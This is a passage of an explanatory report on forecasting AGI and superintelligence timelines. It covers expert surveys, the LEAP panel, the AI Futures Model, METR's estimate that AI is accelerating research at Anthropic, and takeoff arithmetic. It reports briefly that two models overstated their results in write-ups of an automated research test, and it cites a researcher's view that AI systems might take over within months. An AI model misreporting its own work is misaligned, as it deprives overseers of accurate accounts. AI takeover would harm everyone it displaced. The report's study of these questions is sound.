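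### The LEAP panel's AGI question

The LEAP panel gave its AGI forecast in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile employee, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

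The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People usually quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast:

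| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these numbers the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (This is an approximation, because the medians of two separate answers need not belong to the same person.)

The question also has panellists predict what the panel will say rather than what AI will be able to do. A panellist might expect the system in 2045 but think that colleagues will take another five years to acknowledge it, especially if they raise their standards as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute has already corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected that it had presented such predictions as panellists' own views.

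The LEAP date is still surprisingly late. The panel's median is three years later than the 2023 survey's median for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task and LEAP's target leaves out physical work and up to a tenth of the tasks in each job. The wording and the panel's wider membership may each explain some of the gap. The panellists also expected the task horizon to grow much more slowly than recent trends imply, so they may be underestimating the speed of progress generally.

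### Metaculus and the founders of DeepMind

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast, has a long-running question on when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, direct a robot to assemble a model car, and reach fixed scores on exam questions and programming problems. A "weak" version of the question leaves out the robot task. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on the site have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for the version with the robot.

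A date around 2030 on Metaculus does not directly contradict a LEAP date of 2050, because a system could meet the Metaculus criteria without meeting LEAP's. It could assemble the car and pass the tests but still be worse than a good accountant at half of the job.

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI sooner still. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, quoting him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and one test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Digg reported that on 25 November Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg's date is earlier, but "minimal" implies a lower threshold,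 and many systems that met it would fail the general relativity test.

### Every task, or every occupation?

Small changes to a definition can move the forecast date a long way, even when the same people are asked. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. In the median forecast, AI had a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

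The biggest gap of this kind appears in the 2023 survey. The researchers' median date for HLMI was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Full automation means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why it would take another 69 years before every occupation could be automated.

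Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's definition refers to machines that "could be built", so a job counts as automatable even if nobody has automated it. Some respondents may still have pictured actual workplaces, with regulators, unions and customers who prefer a human, and estimated when jobs would be automated rather than when they could be.

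The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *AI Impacts Survey*, asking whether the researchers really expect people to have AI that is better at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". He suspected that they had not thought about it very hard. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

Mowshowitz's suspicion is plausible, and it counts against both dates, because the same population produced both and there is no obvious reason to believe 2047 and dismiss 2116. Adamczewski's reanalysis combines the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. Averaging the two curves would always produce a median between the two dates, but if respondents misunderstood one of the questions, that error would carry over into the average.

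### Asking for a year or for a probability

Because respondents are randomly assigned to the fixed-years or fixed-probabilities version, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average, and any large difference between their answers must come from the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues put this effect at 10 to 15 years for a single definition. People who assign probabilities to given years generally end up with later dates than people who name the years themselves.

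One likely reason is that different answers feel safe in the two versions. Someone unsure about the next 20 years can write "10%" and feel cautious. Someone asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% more or less has to assume that such a year exists, and a date within a normal lifetime comes easily to mind. Neither version is obviously right, so the headline date averages over both.

If a change of format can shift the answer by more than a decade, most respondents probably did not have a firm date in mind before they opened the survey. Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Changes over time, such as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, such as 2047. The team has used almost the same questions each time, so the wording effect should largely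 cancel out.

### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of experts matters.

| Group | Response rate | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on AGI | 65% | 2040 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 |
| Greek AI researchers | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 |

People who chose to attend a conference on AGI expected it eight to ten years earlier than the other respondents did, and were also the most likely to respond. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median, 2040, was also the overall median. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of two general AI conferences, and were more certain of them.

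This is the best evidence that optimists are more likely to enter the field, although it doesn't show that they are wrong. People who think AGI is near have a good reason to work on it, but people who work on it may also know more about it. The most cited authors might have been better informed than both groups, or just older and more attached to other methods.

Forecasts can differ more by where researchers come from than by which conference they attend. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it in about 74. This 44-year gap is larger than most gaps between rival forecasts in the news.

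The AI Impacts surveys avoid the most obvious selection problem by inviting everyone who published at certain venues, whatever their views on AGI. But 85% of those invited in 2023 did not take part. Grace's team looked up many of the invitees and found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to participate as the average invitee. This group expected HLMI earlier, so their lower participation pushed the survey date slightly later. People especially interested in AI safety are probably overrepresented, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so they could not have moved the median very far.

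### How old the answers are

The 2047 date comes from answers researchers gave in October 2023. The journal version of the paper appeared two years later, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large survey. The December 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. These delays matter more than they would in a slower field because the median had just moved 13 years in 14 months.

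Individual forecasters can change their minds faster than that. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying the latest coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin was preparing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it they were getting shorter again.

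In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to the estimate in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The next day, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts were warning superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Lifland and colleagues had just forecast their Superhuman AI Researcher for the same year.

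If forecasters who react quickly move their dates later in one season and earlier in the next, at least some of those moves were overreactions. A survey of thousands of people is slow, but it averages out individual moods. A mood that everyone shares still affects the result, so it is useful to know the month in which people answered.

### Do current methods suffice?

Forecasters who share a definition of AGI and follow the same news may still disagree about whether today's AI methods can reach it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, at the same organisations and with the same data, often draw very different conclusions.

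According to Wiblin, a common view in the industry in October 2025 was that AI could not do significant jobs without some major advance, such as a hundredfold gain in reliability or the ability to keep learning on the job. Then Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents useful for whole projects, with no visible progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Wiblin's best explanation is that developers used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning until errors became rare enough for delegation to save time. This weakens the claim that AI needs a new idea before it can do valuable work.

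Coding results are much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because coding is easy to check automatically and AI companies have put more effort into it than into any other skill. Researchers have tested agents on messier work by having them run simulated vending machines, organise live events and manage a real café and shop. The agents still struggle with such work. Wiblin lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

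Whether forecasters think AGI requires a breakthrough affects the width of their forecasts as well as the dates. Someone who thinks more of the same kind of progress will lead to AGI can extend a trend and get a fairly narrow range of years. That method doesn't work for someone who thinks a breakthrough is missing. If the breakthrough has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about 23 years, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 75. A forecaster who is unsure which view is right should combine the two, with a substantial chance of AGI within a few years and a long tail of later dates.

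### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

A wide range of published dates can come about in two ways. People may be confident and disagree with each other, or they may broadly agree that nobody knows. Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance. If *T* is the arrival date,

total variance of *T* = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's mean dates

Suppose one expert's AGI forecast has a mean of 2035 and another's has a mean of 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each forecast has a variance of 100. The means are each 10 years from their average, 2045, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from individual uncertainty and half from disagreement.

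The LEAP panel resembles this example. After its first three waves, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributed about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and about half to the uncertainty each expert reported. Those waves did not include the 2026 AGI question, but the result gives an idea of what more debate could achieve. If the two experts in the example settled their differences completely, the standard deviation would fall only from about 14 years to 10.

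The quartiles for LEAP's AGI question, 2039 and 2065, reflect the median expert's own uncertainty, which spans 26 years even assuming that AGI arrives this century. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median 10% and 90% dates were 53 years apart. Two experts with medians of 2035 and 2050 can therefore have forecasts that largely overlap. News reports tend to quote only the medians, which makes such forecasts seem contradictory.

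### The incentives of company leaders

Hassabis and Legg, like others at AI companies, have obvious reasons to name an early date. AI companies need enormous investments and compete for a small number of researchers, and both are easier to attract if AGI seems close. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The LEAP panel's forecasts also fall far short of laboratory leaders' warnings, as one would expect if the leaders exaggerate.

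The same gap would appear if company leaders knew more, and they do see unreleased models months before outside panels do. Their recent record fits this explanation rather better. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, the leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while researchers, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated the pace of progress. This is reasonable evidence about how well leaders forecast product launches and test scores, but no leader's AGI date has yet been tested in the same way.

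Some people who don't sell AI also expect AGI soon. Patel runs a podcast, and Lifland and colleagues publish forecasts for a non-profit organisation, so a commercial motive isn't necessary for an early forecast. But independent forecasters can also be a skewed sample, because people who think AGI is decades away rarely make a career of predicting it. Researchers who publish at conferences may be biased towards later dates, since in 2016 they expected their own profession to be automated later than anything else on the list.

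## How do models turn the automation of AI research into a date for AGI?

If AI takes over much of AI research, each improvement in AI would speed up the next, so extending past trends can give the wrong date for AGI. Some forecasters therefore model the research itself. They estimate how much labour and computing power AGI requires, how much of that labour AI can supply, and when the total will be enough.

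### Biological anchors

The best-known early model left automated research out. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report on "biological anchors", which used the human brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. It had four steps:

1. Estimate how much the brain computes. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Turn that into the cost of training. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. Counting all of evolution as training gives about 10⁴¹. Cotra spread her probability over these two anchors and several in between.
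3. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the requirement.
4. Estimate how much computing power a developer could afford each year, and find the year in which it meets the requirement.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the report's median date as about 2050 and describes the report as a forerunner of its own work.

Cotra's assumed rates of growth proved too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing requirement every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over six years, the faster rate cuts the requirement about 500-fold, compared with about fivefold if it halves every two and a half years.

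Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used the same brain-based requirement but added the automation of AI research. It originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The brain-based requirement itself can't be tested until AGI arrives.

### How the AI Futures Model works

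The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, bases its forecast on measurements of what AI can do instead of on the human brain. It keeps Cotra's idea of "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. More effective compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating the trend in METR's task horizon to a length that the forecaster considers sufficient. It then adjusts the estimate for limits on chips, money and energy, which could slow progress, and for AI's help with research, which could speed it up.

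Correcting the shape of the trend has a larger effect. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite task horizon, so the AI Futures Project thinks the horizon's growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, however short it was at the start. With steady four-month doublings, it would grow about a thousandfold in the same period. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, replacing faster-than-exponential growth with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

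No one knows how long a time horizon the Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the judgment to choose a direction, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's judgment already is when coding is fully automated, how fast that judgment improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. Experiments limit that speedup, because a program that an AI writes in a minute may still have to run for a week on thousands of chips.

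Once AI can improve AI without human researchers, the model follows that process up to superintelligence. Each run uses a different set of plausible values for the unknown quantities, and the forecast is the spread of dates across many runs. The AI Futures Project says that only some of these values come from data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses".

### A forecast from three numbers

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues introduced a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. At 1x, AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus 1. If it starts at *u*₀ − 1 and doubles every *d* months, the time until the uplift reaches a target *U* is

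*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results for other inputs.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target | Months needed | Automated Coder |
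|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The target is the most speculative of the three numbers but makes the least difference. Raising it to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, particularly when it is small, because going from 1.04x to 2x takes more doublings than going from 2x to 20x. The forecasts for 2030 and 2027 therefore differ mainly because people disagree about how useful AI was to programmers in August 2026, which they could in principle measure.

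The speedup from AI has been hard to measure. 1.04x is the bottom of the range that METR (2026) found in a trial of software developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound. METR thinks the trial underestimated the benefit, because 30–50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks.

The 4x figure is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

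People may also report how much faster they work when the forecaster needs to know how much more value they produce. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents said AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The increase over working without AI thus grew from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. They expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027, which implies much slower growth.

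The doubling time in the third row also comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported a rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months, but Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to 3.5 months because the newest model was above the company's usual trend. They point out that employees who exaggerate would still give the right growth rate if the exaggeration did not grow. This holds if people overstate AI's extra benefit by a constant factor, but not if they became more enthusiastic when an impressive new model came out.

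Counting code avoids self-reports but has other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

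### The revisions from December to August

With Lifland's median settings, the old *AI 2027* model predicted full coding automation in January 2027, and the first version of the AI Futures Model predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model left out diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of research work, software progress stayed twice as fast forever, even though new ideas become harder to find. A bug also made the old model overstate how much AI speeds up research early on. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments, and updating the estimates of other inputs each added roughly a year.

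The largest revision came more from correcting the model than from new evidence about AI. The next two revisions went in the opposite direction.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. Task horizons had grown faster than expected, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This second change was a judgment about how to interpret task horizons, which measurements alone could not settle.

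Others used similar models but made different judgments. In February, Kwa reduced the model to eight inputs and estimated that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

By August the AI Futures Project had three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on task horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. They gave similar results, but Lifland's 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

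### METR's report on Anthropic

Better evidence about the pace of research came three months later, on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

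The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less specialised for tests than other companies' models.

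METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project then used a figure of 1.7 in its model. If AI accounted for only 20% of the acceleration, the figure would be about 1.2.

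Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the faster progress and a wide range of other evidence of the speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not see the full version. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but METR could still publish its conclusion that it had found none that would stop the acceleration. METR says much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way.

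Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

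### From twice the pace to a date in 2027

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra explains this in three steps.

Progress in effective compute comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If each contributes half, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

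Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

*L* is research labour, *C* is computing power for experiments and *a* is the importance of labour. If *a* is one half, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Researchers therefore have to work four to nine times as fast to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

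Lastly, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final estimate is around 10x, with high uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, but that figure has the same weaknesses as their earlier 4x.

The result depends heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured well. For a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms, labour has to grow 21-fold if *a* is 0.3, about sixfold if it is 0.5, and less than fourfold if it is 0.7.

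The same arithmetic in reverse shows why the report surprised so many forecasters. If researchers work twice as fast and half of all progress comes from algorithms, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2x covered only coding, which is part of a researcher's work. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the AI Futures Model, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November.

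Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
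| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree well, but the methods are far from independent, because nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate, staff self-reports or Anthropic's own figures. A mistake about one company could therefore affect most of the table. The first date also comes from the few runs that matched an outcome that was very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and list possible reasons without choosing one.

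AGI is a further step beyond automated research, because an AI could surpass every AI researcher and still have much to learn about running a hospital, though it might learn quickly. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion of research ability into general ability "very rough".

The condition about a deliberate slowdown is serious. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic was speeding up its own AI development at the time.

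### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The acceleration could be real but have a cause other than coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed once, in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

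Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that AI capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it said it had interviewed those involved and that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. In that fit, progress still accelerates considerably after the jump, but by less than it would in a fit without the jump.

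METR's position is compatible with much of this. It agrees that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers only to what was keeping progress fast in October 2026. The dispute is about whether AI has taken over from those other causes. Anthropic removed the part containing the evidence that persuaded METR.

### Can AI do research by itself?

If AI were close to replacing researchers, one would expect it to complete research projects alone. Recent tests have mostly found that it can't.

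*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they did not fully solve the task and already knew about the method.

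The comparison is demanding because the human method is a published success, chosen from many that researchers tried, most of which presumably failed. A typical researcher given the same budget might not have matched it either. The test also covers only one invention.

In July 2026, CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published, and had those researchers judge the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model made the same kinds of mistakes. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the people running the study had recorded their predictions beforehand. Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but their judgment is closer to real scientific review than a test score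 is.

Other experiments fit the same pattern. Prime Intellect let recent models run their own research without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable set a record for quickly training a small image classifier. Its main idea was to start with small images and enlarge them during training, which was new to that contest but standard in a similar one with larger images. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own staff's work and concluded that the models could not yet do that work.

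AI does better when people have settled the method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague instruction. According to Anthropic, people now make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in work between major breakthroughs.

### How both sets of evidence could be right

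AI can greatly speed up a company's progress even if it cannot invent anything. If people still do a tenth of the research at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, research goes ten times as fast, which is about the labour uplift that Cotra inferred. Epoch AI and CRUX tested whether AI could also do the tenth left to people. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models still lag on work that takes judgment.

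In this example, research also cannot speed up by more than 10x until AI takes over some of what people still do, so a large acceleration today need not lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher next year. That depends on how quickly AI's judgment is improving, which is the second stage of the AI Futures Model. In the median run behind the February 2027 date, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with agents that reached 15% and 2% of one human invention a few weeks later.

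However, Epoch AI and CRUX tested publicly available models, while METR saw scores for stronger models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic can also spend far more on running its models than Epoch AI could. If the internal models have much better judgment, the early date could be right even though the public models failed the tests. Epoch AI could check this by repeating its test on the strongest unreleased models, using a method too recent for those models to have learned about.

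Progress over the coming months will also help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic sped up only because it was late to large-scale reinforcement learning, its progress should continue at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is now driving the acceleration and its judgment is improving, the rate should keep rising well beyond that.

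## What can be said about the time from AGI to superintelligence?

An AI that matched the best AI researchers could work on its own successors. Superintelligence might follow AGI within months if each improvement made the next one come sooner, but it could take decades if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

### Good's argument

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described what he called an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that people would "more probable than not" build such a machine within the twentieth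 century. That forecast was wrong, but Good's argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, whereas AGI only matches skilled people. At first, AGI would add more workers at that level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

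The argument also leaves open how much better each new machine would be. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, even an endless series would add up to only twice the first improvement. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore treated the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

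### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far above it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the fast version absurd because scientific and engineering projects do not happen that quickly. This objection has little force against a takeoff of a year or two.

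The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval. AI Impacts looked for past cases where output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, both from before 3000 BC, for which output estimates are very rough.

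The two definitions can give different speeds for the same takeoff. A company might build superintelligence in a few months and keep it in-house, leaving world output almost unchanged. For this reason, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* rejects economic growth as a measure of takeoff speed.

### The feedback condition

A simple equation shows when AI progress would speed itself up. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work it can do on a fixed set of chips, and let *L* be research labour. Then

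d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *L*

The number *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *L* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(1−*β*).

Researchers usually write *r* = 1/*β*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of *A* takes *q* = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so ten doublings take (1 − *q*¹⁰) / (1 − *q*) times as long as the first.

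| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 |

Ten doublings make *A* about a thousand times larger. If the first took six months, all ten would take about three years at *r* = 1.2 and twelve years at *r* = 0.8. At *r* = 1.2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about nine times the length of the first, so it must stop being accurate at some point.

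If *r* is just above 1, growth accelerates slowly. For growth to become ten times as fast, *A* must double about 20 times (a millionfold improvement) at *r* = 1.2, but only about seven times at *r* = 1.9.

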